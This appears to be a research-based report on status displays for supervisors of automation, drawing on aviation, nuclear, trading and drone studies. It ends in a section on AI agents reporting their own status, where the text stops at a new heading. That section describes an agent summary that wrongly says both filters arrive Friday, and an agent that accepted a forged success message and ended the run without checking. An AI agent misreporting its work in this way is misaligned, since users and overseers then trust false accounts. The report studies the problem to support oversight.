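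Hospitals that used the machine later asked AECL for a printed log to help diagnose faults, but an AECL representative said the computer did not have enough memory. Leveson and Turner argue that without such records, investigators cannot tell whether a sensor gave the wrong information, the software gave the wrong command or a device failed on its own. AECL had blamed the Hamilton overdose on a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault.

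### Confirming success and reporting failure

Under the NRC guidelines, automated systems should confirm that the actions an operator orders are complete, but their messages should not interrupt the operator's work unless necessary. These aims conflict when a system completes hundreds of actions a day.

Confirming every completion removes the ambiguity of silence, but it takes up the supervisor's attention. Suppose a system performs 600 actions in an eight-hour shift and three of them fail. If the supervisor spends five seconds on each message, reading them all takes 50 minutes, and the three failures are easy to miss because 199 out of every 200 messages require no response.

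Knight's staff received a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August but did not act on it. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that named the order-sending software and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". According to the SEC, the emails offered a chance to find and fix the fault before trading began. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived, so sending more would probably not have helped.

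A reasonable compromise is to record successes quietly and show failures and unmet expectations prominently. An expectation is unmet when something is overdue or a result does not match the order. Displays need to show unmet expectations because a crashed program cannot report its own failure. In that case, a display could read "Backup due by 02:30; no report received."

Knight's loss shows that such an expectation can be as simple as a broker not buying more shares for an order it has already filled. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the software with those entering it. That comparison would have worked even if nobody knew about Power Peg or the eighth server. Senior staff did see large positions building up in one account on a screen, but the screen generated no alerts and did not show the account's $2 million limit, so they had to know the figure.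 Its reports also became late and inaccurate when trading was heavy.

The weakness of this compromise is that somebody has to set the expectations. Deadlines that are too tight produce false alarms, and if nobody set a deadline for an action, its absence goes unreported. A running total helps with the second problem and takes little attention to read. "597 completed, 3 failed, none overdue; updated 10 seconds ago" fits on one line, and a supervisor who expected 700 actions can see that some are missing.

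Some successes still deserve a prominent message, mainly those a supervisor is waiting for before taking the next step. An operator about to switch off the main pump, for example, should not have to search a list to find out whether the backup is moving water.

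## Whether supervisors notice a change of status

Supervisors can miss or misunderstand a change of status even when the display shows it correctly and on time. They may not look at the indication, may look without registering it, or may register it without understanding what will follow. A brighter signal may help a supervisor who has not looked, but it does little for one who has read the label and doesn't know what the equipment does in that mode.

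Most of the evidence comes from airline cockpits, because researchers can put a pilot in a simulator, change the autopilot's mode and record where the pilot's eyes go.

### Twenty pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published one of the fullest of these experiments in 2007. Mumaw had described the set-up in *What's it doing now?* (2000), when the analysis was just beginning. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all current on the Boeing 747-400, flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles. An experimenter acted as the other pilot. Afterwards the pilots took a test of how well they understood the automation.

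*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review for the FAA, describes a study in which researchers made the mode annunciator show the wrong mode three times during a flight, while the aircraft went on behaving as before. Each time, between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at the false label. Only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that it was wrong.

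The pilots spent 31% of their time looking at the main flight display, 25% looking at the map and 2.5% looking at the mode annunciator. Their glances at the annunciator lasted 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.6 seconds for the other instruments on the main display. They frequently failed to check modes they had selected themselves and also missed changes the automation made.

The false labels were a harsh test because they had no effect on the aircraft. A pilot who checked the altitude and speed would have found nothing wrong. In another event, which did affect the aircraft, the pilots had to enter a new cruising altitude, and this switched the automation to a mode labelled "VNAV ALT". In that mode, the aircraft stays level at the point where it should start down, unless the pilot takes an extra step.

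In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman report that four of the 20 pilots restored the correct mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the "VNAV ALT" label but did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not know why. A more conspicuous label might have helped the seven who apparently never looked, but it would not have been enough for the nine who did.

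Four out of 20 is 20%, but with so few pilots, the true share among all 747 pilots could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, even if these 20 were a random sample. The experiment is better evidence that experienced pilots can look at a correct indication and miss its meaning than of how often they do so.

### Watching the aircraft instead of the annunciator

A year earlier, Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker had tracked the eyes of 12 professional pilots on a simulated flight from Amsterdam to London. Their simulator had Boeing 737 displays, and both pilots in each crew were participants. Sarter's review gives the results for 418 mode changes, of which the pilots made 247 and the automation 171.

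| When the pilot looked at the annunciator | Share of mode changes |
|---|---|
| Within 10 seconds | 47% |
| After 10 to 20 seconds | 13% |
| Never | About 40% |

Pilots were about as likely to check a change the automation had made as one they had made themselves. They relied little on the annunciator and kept track of the autopilot in various other ways. Other eye-tracking studies found that pilots prefer to judge the automation by the aircraft's speed, altitude and attitude.

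Relying on the altimeter rather than the mode annunciator is often sensible, because the altimeter shows what the aircraft is doing, whereas the annunciator shows only which mode the automation is in. A pilot who selects a descent and sees the altitude falling knows from a measurement that the descent is in progress. But this method cannot reveal an armed mode, which has had no effect yet, or a change whose effect comes much later. In the 747 experiment, the altitude was correct under "VNAV ALT" until the aircraft should have started down.

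Briefly highlighting each change does not solve the problem. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes Boeing research in which 30% to 40% of mode changes went undetected although a green box appeared around each new label. The reason may be that pilots look at the annunciator too rarely. In the 747 experiment, they spent 2.5% of the time on it, in glances of 0.4 seconds, which works out to about one glance every 16 seconds. If those glances came at random, a box that lasted 10 seconds would disappear unseen just over half the time. This is only a rough estimate, because real glances cluster around busy moments, but a highlight that stayed until the pilot acknowledged it would not depend on when the pilot happened to look.

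Glance rates also vary between studies. Dill and Young (2015), a study covered in Sarter's review, recorded ten airline crews flying approaches in a NASA simulator. The pilot flying looked at the annunciator about every 9.5 seconds and the pilot monitoring about every 4.1 seconds. Approaches involve many mode changes, and these scenarios included unexpected events, so crews had more reason to look than they would during an uneventful cruise.

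A second person helps less if both people tend to miss the same changes. In the study by Björklund and colleagues, the pilot flying looked at 56% of mode changes and the other pilot at 65%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 15% of changes. If they tended to miss the same ones, the figure could be as high as 35%. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, tracked where both pilots looked in 17 Boeing 737 crews and found that the monitoring pilot's gaze paralleled the flying pilot's instead of complementing it. The second pilot may therefore miss the same changes as the first, much as Citibank's three approvers shared one mistaken belief.

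What the second person looks at seems to matter. In another simulator study in Sarter's review, six Airbus crews had to discover that the captain's and first officer's airspeed readings were slowly drifting apart. Pilots who spent more time checking the other pilot's display found the fault sooner.

### When looking is not enough

Eye trackers record where people look, which is weaker evidence of what they notice than it appears. Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots' minds wander during long periods of monitoring, and that a pilot may face a display while working out a complicated radio message. People also tend to see what they expect, as in the crash of Spanair flight 5022, where a visual check of the flaps did not reveal that they were wrongly set for take-off.

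An experiment by Diez and colleagues (2001), also in Sarter's review, shows that pilots can glance at a mode label and remember little of it. Five Boeing 777 pilots flew a desktop simulator, and the researchers interrupted them six times to ask what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude, airspeed and position quite accurately, but they could report only that some automation mode was engaged, not which one. They had tended to look 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the items they recalled correctly. The memory test probably exaggerates the problem, because a pilot can notice a label, act on it and then forget it. The sample was also very small.

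To find out which failure occurred, a researcher needs to know what the supervisor understood and did, as well as where they looked.

| Failure | What a researcher would find | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | No glance at the indication | A cue that works without a direct look |
| Looking without registering | A glance, but the supervisor cannot report the status when asked | A larger visible difference between the old status and the new one |
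| Registering without understanding | The supervisor reads out the status but predicts the wrong behaviour | A label that describes the consequence, and training |

The label "VNAV ALT", for example, needs the third remedy. A label reading "Will not descend" would have given the pilots the information they needed, even if they had forgotten how the mode worked.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco in clear weather hit the sea wall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The crew had let the speed fall far too low, believing that the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust, was controlling it.

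The NTSB's 2014 report explains how this happened. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying selected a mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. But the altitude set in the autopilot was above the aircraft, so the automation started a climb. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode labelled "HOLD", in which it stays engaged but leaves the levers where the pilot put them. The autothrottle therefore did not add thrust as the aircraft slowed.

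Li, Horn and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot’s Monitoring Performance*, set out what a 777 pilot has to do to work out what is controlling the speed:

1. Read the autothrottle's label.
2. Remember which labels mean that the autothrottle is controlling speed. "SPD" does. "HOLD" and "THR" do not, although the autothrottle is engaged.
3. If the label is not "SPD", read the label for pitch, the angle of the aircraft's nose.
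4. Remember which pitch modes control speed by raising or lowering the nose. "FLCH SPD", the label for flight level change, is one of them.
5. Check that the autopilot is engaged, because otherwise it is not moving the nose.

On flight 214 the autothrottle was in "HOLD", the pitch mode was "FLCH SPD" and the autopilot was off. No automatic system was controlling the speed, although one label contained "SPD". Each label was correct, but the crew had to combine three facts during a busy approach to work out that the speed was not under automatic control. A display could have shown this directly.

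The NTSB held the crew mainly responsible. It found that they mismanaged the descent, that the pilot flying unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, and that the crew monitored airspeed inadequately and were too slow to abandon the landing. It also found that the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems contributed, because Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described those systems inadequately, which made a mode error more likely. Other contributing factors included fatigue and inadequate supervision by the instructor pilot.

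The airspeed was displayed throughout, and Li and colleagues think that a traditional check of the nose angle and engine power would have revealed the danger early. That is a strong argument against blaming the annunciator alone. However, a pilot who believes that the autothrottle is holding the speed has less reason to check it. Pilots can usually neglect the annunciator safely because they watch the aircraft's speed and altitude instead, but in this case a mistake about the mode weakened the check that should have revealed it.

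### Cues at the edge of vision and on the skin

A supervisor who is busy with one display can't look at all the others, so researchers have tried cues that people can notice without looking directly at them. People are good at detecting movement and changes in brightness at the edge of their visual field, and they can feel a vibration wherever they are looking.

Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested vibration alerts on 21 flight instructors in a simulator. One group learned of changes in the automation only from the usual visual display, another only from a vibrating device on the wrist, and a third from both. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that the pilots with vibration noticed nearly all the changes, while those with only the visual display noticed 83%. The advantage was largest when pilots were busiest. Pilots sometimes missed a vibration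 while using the arm with the device, and vibration from the aircraft itself might hide the signal.

Nikolic and Sarter used the same kind of simulator to test two visual cues, a more conspicuous version of the annunciator and a strip of light along the bottom of the monitors. Instructor pilots noticed more changes, and noticed them faster, with these cues than with the standard annunciator. But Sarter acknowledges in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that they still missed a considerable number. A follow-up study found that a cue that suddenly appears is much less noticeable against a moving background with similar colours. Modern cockpit displays usually have such backgrounds, which is one likely reason pilots missed the changes.

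Ten years after the vibration study, a test outside aviation produced a similar result. In *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues* (2009), Hameed, Ferris and colleagues had 30 engineering students check sums on a screen while supervising a simulated water system for a space shuttle. The ordinary signal that the water system needed attention was an exclamation mark over a clock icon. The alternatives were a flashing green circle away from the sums or a vibration on the fingers.

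Two other experiments kept the cues on the instruments but changed their position or appearance. In *The evaluation of pilot’s situational awareness during mode changes*, Li, White and colleagues (2016) moved a Boeing 747's annunciator from the main display to the panel just below the windscreen. Li, Horn and colleagues left a Boeing 777's annunciator in place and drew a green border around the speed, altitude or heading whenever the automation was controlling it.

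| Change to the display | Participants | Usual display | Changed display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration on the wrist | 21 flight instructors, in three groups | 83% of changes noticed; about 5 seconds to respond to one type of event | Nearly all noticed; about 2 seconds for the same event |
| Flashing circle away from the task | 30 students | 83.3% of signals noticed | 99.2% |
| Vibration on the fingers | The same 30 students | 83.3% of signals noticed | 99.2% |
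| Annunciator below the windscreen | 19 pilots and aerospace engineers | Longer glances | Shorter glances |
| Green border around controlled values | 20 people with 40 to 11,000 flying hours | 3.5 mode changes called out on average | 4.8 |

The results for vibration are the most convincing because two different tasks gave nearly the same figures. The evidence for moving the annunciator is the weakest. Shorter glances may mean that the label was easier to read, but they do not show that people noticed more changes, and Li and colleagues note that the sample was small.

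Participants in the green border test watched recordings of an approach and had to call out every change to the annunciator, which is easier than ordinary monitoring. The instructions also emphasised noticing a new label over understanding it, so the result is weak evidence of whether the border would prevent another accident like Asiana 214. On that flight, this design would have shown the danger by leaving the airspeed without a border, and people are often slow to notice that something is missing.

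People in most of these experiments also knew that signals were coming. In the student experiment, a signal arrived in half of the ten-second trials, and participants answered a questionnaire about it after each trial. Real supervisors may wait months for the change that matters. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, pooled 25 simulator studies to see how often pilots missed unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light. Pilots missed 48% of events that were a complete surprise and 29% of those that followed an earlier surprise. The difference came from events outside the window, since pilots missed 41% of events inside the cockpit in both cases. Repeated tests may therefore not exaggerate a cue's effectiveness as much as one might fear, but these figures combine small studies of very different events.

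### How much a cue can tell

If a cue shows what changed, and not only that something changed, the supervisor can decide whether to look now or later instead of having to stop work to find out.

In the two cockpit experiments, visual cues distinguished two kinds of mode change by colour, and vibrations did so by occurring on the inner or outer side of the wrist. Pilots misidentified one of 576 changes with the visual cues and seven of 168 with vibration. Hameed and colleagues' signals carried more information, with position showing which part of the water system needed attention, pulse rate showing the job's importance, and duration showing how long the job would take.

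| What the signal conveyed | Correct interpretations |
|---|---|
| Part of the system | 95.1% |
| Importance | 88.2% |
| Time the job would take | 83.1% |
| All three together | 70.7% |

The last figure is about what independent errors would produce, since 95.1% × 88.2% × 83.1% is 70%. Each extra fact therefore adds its own chance of error, so it seems better for a cue to convey one or two facts reliably and leave the rest to the screen. Importance would be a good choice, because the students mostly used it to decide whether to switch tasks.

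### Sound

A sound can reach someone who is looking elsewhere and does not require a device on the skin. Its main weakness is that it competes with other things people need to hear. Li, Horn and colleagues cite an experiment in which continuous sounds kept operators informed about a task they were monitoring but interfered with their other work. Hameed and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which pilots made far fewer errors on listening tasks when air traffic control sent an interrupting instruction as text instead of speech.

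A sound that signals routine completions could therefore make a supervisor miss a colleague's question. Sounds are better suited to the few changes that justify an interruption, but even then they may fail. Mumaw and Billman describe accidents in which disoriented pilots kept pushing the nose down while a warning repeated the word "terrain", in some cases for as long as 10 seconds.

Feedback can also come from the control itself. *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* compared ways to help people remember which mode a text editor was in. Some people switched modes with the keyboard and others with a foot pedal, with or without a visual reminder. Both the pedal and the visual reminder reduced errors, the pedal more so. Text editing is very different from flying, however, and a pedal can indicate only a mode that the person has chosen, so it would not reveal a change made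 by the automation unless the automation also moved the pedal, as Norman's autopilots moved the control wheel.

### Steady, flashing and coloured signals

Flashing attracts attention because the brightness keeps changing. It becomes less useful as more things flash, since each new signal has to stand out among others that are also changing. A common solution is to make a signal flash when the status changes and hold it steady once the supervisor acknowledges it, so that the supervisor can tell a new change from one they have already seen.

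Designers also use flashing to show that an action is in progress, for example while a valve is moving. If a panel uses flashing for both purposes, a flashing lamp could mean "the valve is still moving" or "the valve has stopped and you have not acknowledged it". The designer should use flashing for only one of these meanings and show the other with a different sign, such as an arrow or the word "moving".

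The speed of the flash matters because glances are short. If a lamp is on for half a second and off for half a second, a glance of 0.4 seconds, the average for the annunciator in the 747 experiment, will fall entirely within the lit half 10% of the time and entirely within the dark half another 10%. In one glance out of five, therefore, a supervisor cannot tell a flashing lamp from one that is steadily lit or off. At three flashes a second, each lit or dark period lasts only about 0.17 seconds, so every such glance includes a change. Very fast flashing, however, can look like a steady light.

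Colour is quick to recognise but unreliable on its own. Some people cannot distinguish red from green, and glare or a faded lamp can make colours hard to tell apart. Manufacturers also use different colour codes, for example for armed autopilot modes. Adding a second cue, such as position, shape or a word, protects against all of these problems. For example, "Pump B stopped" next to a hollow circle means the same thing when shown in black and white.

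### What an unlit lamp means

In 1972, as the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 prepared to land at Miami, a lamp that confirms the landing gear is down and locked did not come on because its bulb had burned out. The crew had unintentionally disengaged part of the autopilot, and the aircraft slowly descended into the Everglades while they investigated the lamp. Wickens and colleagues cite the crash as a case of people failing to notice both the disengagement and a low-altitude alert.

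The unlit lamp could mean that the gear was not locked or that the lamp was broken. The crew were right to treat it as a possible danger, but the failed bulb took up attention they needed to monitor the aircraft's altitude.

At Three Mile Island, operators felt reassured by an unlit lamp, which they took to mean that the relief valve was closed. A burned-out bulb would have looked the same. If a designer has to use a single lamp, lighting it for the safe condition is therefore safer, because a broken lamp then causes a needless check instead of hiding a fault. But a needless check can also be dangerous if nobody keeps watching everything else, as happened on Flight 401.

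Two lamps give the supervisor more information than one. For example, switches at each end of a valve's travel can control one lamp for "open" and another for "closed".

| "Open" lamp | "Closed" lamp | What the supervisor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Lit | Unlit | The valve is open |
| Unlit | Lit | The valve is closed |
| Unlit | Unlit | The valve is between positions, or a lamp, a switch or the power has failed |
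| Lit | Lit | A switch or its wiring is faulty |

A supervisor can no longer mistake a broken bulb for a closed valve. The third row, with both lamps dark, is still ambiguous because the supervisor also sees it during every normal movement. A time limit helps. If the valve normally takes eight seconds to move, both lamps may be dark for that long without cause for concern, but after 15 seconds the panel should show "position unknown".

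A button that lights every lamp on the panel can rule out a burned-out bulb in a second or two. It tests only the lamps, so the switches and their wiring need a separate check. An empty space on a computer screen can be ambiguous in the same way as an unlit lamp, since it might mean "closed", "no data" or "not yet loaded". A visible symbol for missing data lets the supervisor tell these apart.

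## How much status to show: experiments on summaries and detail

A supervisor can read the full status of a single action but needs a summary to follow dozens, and that summary may hide the one action that has failed.

Some automation does not need a status display. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, see little reason to show drivers how electronic stability control works while it corrects a loss of grip. Boeing likewise left MCAS out of the 737 MAX's cockpit displays and the pilots' manual. This software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty sensor readings triggered it in two fatal crashes, and the pilots struggled to counter it. Skraaning and colleagues still warn that showing everything would overload people, and they want designers to test choices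 about what to show in realistic conditions.

### Forty actions in four formats

Suppose an automated system is restarting a water treatment works. It has 40 actions to perform, such as opening valves and starting pumps. At 10:50, 26 are completed, 4 are in progress and 7 are pending. Valve 12 has failed to open. The system has also lost contact with pumps 7 and 9, so it cannot detect whether they started.

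| Format | What it shows | What the supervisor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Overall bar | "65% complete" | That anything is wrong |
| Task list | Valve 12 failed; pumps 7 and 9 are unknown | How the three problems are connected |
| Timeline | Both pumps stopped reporting at 10:42; the filters are due to start at 10:55 | Where the equipment sits in the works |
| Process diagram | Pump 7 feeds the pipe that valve 12 is blocking | When the problems began and what is due next |

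If pump 7 did start, it is pushing water against a closed valve and may overheat. This is the most urgent fact, and only the diagram shows it. The timeline shows that two pumps stopped reporting in the same minute, which is more likely to mean a shared network fault than two separate breakdowns.

Turning the overall indicator red whenever any action is in trouble improves it only in small systems. If each action has a 1% chance of being in trouble at a given moment, independently of the others, an indicator for 40 actions will be red a third of the time. An indicator for 400 actions will be red 98% of the time, and people will stop looking at it. Once red, it also can't show a second failure. An average can hide even the first, since one failure among 400 actions lowers it by only a quarter of a percentage point. A running count of the actions in each status, such as "26 completed, 4 in progress,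 7 pending, 1 failed, 2 unknown", avoids these problems.

A task list should put problems first. If three of 40 rows show problems, the screen fits 15 rows, and the order is unrelated to status, the chance that all three problems are visible without scrolling is less than 5%.

Tables of numbers are a poor substitute for any of these formats. In a 2002 paper on automatic controllers used in refineries and paper mills, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues found that tables spread over several pages did not effectively help operators monitor the controllers or diagnose problems. Johnsen (2011) includes the paper in *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, a collection of talks and articles on control rooms.

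### Keeping the detail one step away

Most designs for supervising many actions combine a permanent summary with details the supervisor can open. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes one for fighter pilots who manage several drones. A bar at the top shows the chance of mission success. Below it are bars for meeting the objectives and for risk, and icons that turn yellow or red when something is wrong. In the paper's example, the top bar shows 40%, and red icons show that the problem lies in the assignment of tasks and the danger to the pilot's own drones. Clicking the timing icon opens a timeline of every drone's tasks.

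The top bar looks like a progress bar but shows a forecast, so a pilot in a hurry could read "40%" as the share of the mission already flown. Fighter pilots helped develop the design but have not yet tested it. In earlier simulations of the same icon-based approach, airline and drone pilots accurately identified abnormal states.

In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues describe a NASA ground station from which one person follows up to 30 aircraft. It combines a list, a timeline and a map, and uses the same colours for urgency on the list and the map. Each alert also shows whether the operator has to act or someone else, such as the pilot, is responsible. Showing who is responsible would also help at the water works, because a failed valve needs less of the supervisor's attention if a repair crew is already working on it.

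Four flight dispatchers and two pilots tried the station with and without extra features, including an electronic checklist that showed the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue. All six preferred the version with the extra features. Their ratings do not measure how quickly anyone found a problem.

### Three experiments with nuclear operators

Researchers call automation "transparent" when people can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on transparency with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator.

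The first two experiments dealt with automation that runs individual parts of the plant. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists the main types, including controllers that regulate a temperature or pressure and programs that switch groups of components on or off in sequence. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, reports that the researchers added two things to the usual displays: indications of automatic activity next to the component concerned, and separate displays with details of controllers and programs. Some crews also heard spoken messages about what the automation was doing.

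Crews with these additions responded faster when something went wrong, detected more deviations in the plant, achieved more of their goals and found the work less demanding. They rated their own understanding of the situation higher only in the second experiment, when the spoken messages included both what had failed and why.

In the third experiment, the automation took over whole procedures and started up the plant from cold. New displays showed what had already happened, which part of the sequence was running, what would come next and any alerts. This time the displays did not improve the crews' awareness, workload or success in reaching their goals. Crews detected fewer deviations in the plant and did less checking of their own.

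The main display, described in Jamieson's slides in Johnsen's collection, showed the start-up as a circle divided into sectors, one for each part of the procedure. When the automation ran into a problem, it paused until an operator dealt with it and pressed "Continue". Operators liked the design, and it increased their trust in the automation. They thought it gave a good overview and helped them predict what would happen, but they found the strategy unclear when the automation paused and they had to step in.

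More trust combined with worse detection is dangerous, and a survey of the operators' opinions would not have revealed the combination. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that crews could not watch both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

The third experiment does not show which change caused the problem, because it differed from the first two in what the automation did and in where its status appeared. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, it also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty. Putting the automation's status on the plant diagram might have worked better, but the experiment did not test that.

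### Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants defend a military base with unmanned vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. An AI model proposed plans, and participants had to choose the best one. The basic display showed only each plan. A fuller one added the reasons for it, and the fullest also showed the expected outcome and how uncertain it was.

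According to van de Merwe and colleagues, participants shown more information accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones. Questionnaires and eye-tracking showed no increase in workload. The effect on trust is less clear. Mercado and colleagues reported that trust increased, but Skraaning and colleagues point out that the increase appeared only in certain blocks of the data.

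These participants judged proposals before anything had happened, so the study is good evidence about what an approval screen should contain, but it does not show whether the same information helps people notice that an approved plan is going wrong.

### Three displays for one drone

Kaber, in *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control*, reports an experiment that is closer to monitoring action status. It involved 48 people with no experience of supervising drones. Each used one of three displays on four simulated surveillance flights:

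- The standard display, based on commercial software, showed each reading next to its normal range and numbered the waypoints on the route.
- The reduced display left out the ranges and numbers. Participants had to remember the normal values or look them up on paper.
- The enhanced display added an alert icon when a reading left its range, and changed the colour of each waypoint after the drone had passed it. It also had tools that calculated distances and coordinates.

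| Result | Reduced | Standard | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings detected | 81.0% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Average time to detect a warning | 9.7 seconds | 9.8 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Questions about the drone and mission answered correctly | 82% | 91% | 95% |
| Average error in distances | 21.4% | 12.9% | 0.8% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 49 | 44 | 37 |

The normal ranges are probably much of the reason people detected more warnings with the standard display than with the reduced one. Without them, people missed more than twice as many warnings. The alert icons more than halved the time people took to detect a warning, but the further rise in the share detected was not statistically significant. A designer with little space might therefore start by adding the normal range to each reading.

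The improvement in distances is weaker evidence about the effect of transparency, because the enhanced display calculated the distances for participants and so had more automation as well as more information. The extra automation may also explain part of the reduction in workload.

Kaber did not measure trust. The automated aids never made a mistake, and participants knew the system could not fail completely. This made the effect of the displays easier to isolate, but left open whether people would notice if an alert icon failed to appear.

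### Why the results disagree

The location of the information seems to matter as much as the amount. In the drone experiment and the first two nuclear experiments, much of the new information was next to the reading or component it described. In the third nuclear experiment, operators had to look away from the plant to see the new information.

Professionals may also need different help from beginners. A licensed operator already knows many normal ranges, so showing them on a screen may help less than it helped Kaber's participants. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that 12 of their 17 experiments used people without relevant expertise, mostly students or members of the public. Only four used people who did the job in question, and two of those studied ordinary drivers. For a newer study, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues recruited 34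 ship navigators to interpret information from an automated system for avoiding collisions and groundings.

A display can seem better than it is when it is tested with automation that never fails, because people who accept every recommendation score as well as people who check each one carefully. In Mercado's experiment, some recommendations were wrong, so these two groups could get different scores.

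Even that test is easier than some real failures. In *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning (2024) lists cases where the automation works as designed but hides a fault in the equipment, like the controller that keeps refilling a leaking tank. Two automatic systems may also work against each other. Skraaning's laboratory in Norway is now running experiments on how operators handle such failures and what might help them.

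Results can also depend on how awareness is measured. In an experiment on helicopters working with drones, Roth, Schulte and colleagues (2020) measured participants' awareness of the situation in two ways. Extra information improved their scores on questions about the situation but did not change their ratings of their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may measure confidence more than awareness. Direct questions such as "Which actions have failed?" are a better test of a status display.

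### Has the research caught up?

In 2010, O'Hara and colleagues wrote that researchers had studied interface design for automation considerably less than they had studied trust or levels of automation. They added that the existing work dealt with very general display features instead of specific designs.

There is much more research now. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments published since 2000, and the oldest that met their criteria was from 2014. A later review by Saghafian and colleagues drew on a search that identified 223 relevant articles from 2013 to 2023, 15 of them about shipping. These counts don't show whether the field has caught up with research on trust.

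The complaint about specific designs still largely holds. All 17 experiments in the 2022 review compared displays containing more information with displays containing less. To find out whether a list, a timeline or a diagram works best, researchers would need to put the same information in each.

### Showing status and explaining reasons

The evidence that information about action status helps monitoring is more direct. Kaber's displays and those in the first two nuclear experiments improved detection, although the nuclear displays included some information about causes. Two drone experiments by Chen, Campbell and colleagues (2014 and 2015) also suggest that status information helps. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that showing changes to a drone's past, present or planned path improved supervisors' awareness, and that information about what the drones could do reduced workload. The third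 nuclear experiment is the main evidence against assuming that more status information always helps.

No participant in these experiments had to find one failed action and two of unknown status among 40. The case for counts and for lists that put problems first therefore rests mostly on reasoning like that in the water works example.

Explaining the reasons for a recommendation helps most clearly when someone has to accept or reject it, and recent experiments suggest that the benefit depends on what the explanation contains. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding ship collisions. Explaining beforehand which factors the aid considered made people follow its advice more and perform better. Showing the aid's confidence in each recommendation had no such benefit. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that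 additional information improved performance only when it accompanied a recommendation.

Outside such decisions, giving reasons may only add to what people have to read. Guznov, Lyons and colleagues (2020) had people supervise a robot that described what it saw and did. Messages that also gave the purpose of each move, such as avoiding a collision, did not improve awareness, and more text increased the workload people reported.

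Letting supervisors open the reasons for a status when they want them would save space, but it may not improve their decisions. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that more information helped people use automation accurately, but that letting them choose the amount was no better than giving them a fixed amount. Supervisors also have to know there is a problem before they look for an explanation. At the water works, "valve 12 failed" should therefore always be visible, while the reason it failed can appear when the supervisor clicks.

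## AI agents that report their own status

An AI agent often writes its own status messages, whereas a valve controller sends messages that a programmer wrote in advance. The language model that chooses each of the agent's steps also generates the sentence describing it, so the agent may report "I've ordered the filters" without any check that the order was placed.

An ordinary shopping program displays "Order placed" because a line of code runs after the shop's server replies. A language model generates the same words because they fit the conversation so far. They are likely to be right when the conversation includes the shop's reply, as it often does, but the model can write them just as fluently after an error or without having sent the order. A self-reported status may be based on a command, an acknowledgement, a measurement or none of these, and a supervisor cannot tell which from the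 wording.

### One purchase, from plan to summary

Suppose a user asks an agent to order two water filters for less than $60, with delivery by Friday. A program called a harness passes the model's order to the shop and the shop's reply back to the model.

| Stage | What the user sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Compare three shops, then order two filters" | The agent |
| Approval | "Buy two filters for $54?" | The agent's wording; the harness can add the amount and the shop's name from the order itself |
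| Tool call | Item 4471, quantity 2 | The agent fills in the order, and the harness records exactly what it sent |
| Tool result | "Order 8812 received. One item on back order" | The shop |
| Order page, an hour later | "One sent, one due on the 19th" | The shop |
| Final summary | "Done! Both filters will arrive on Friday" | The agent |

The summary is wrong about one filter, although the agent had received the correct information. A user who reads only the last line won't discover the error until Friday. If the screen showed the shop's reply next to the summary, the user could see the conflict immediately.

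The tool result can also be wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on deliberately altered tasks. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item to Amazon and received a forged message that the request had succeeded. It ended the run at the fifth step without checking the order's status. The agent repeated what the message said, so the problem could be found only by checking the order again, not by comparing the agent's summary with the tool result.

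### Three studies of Magentic-UI

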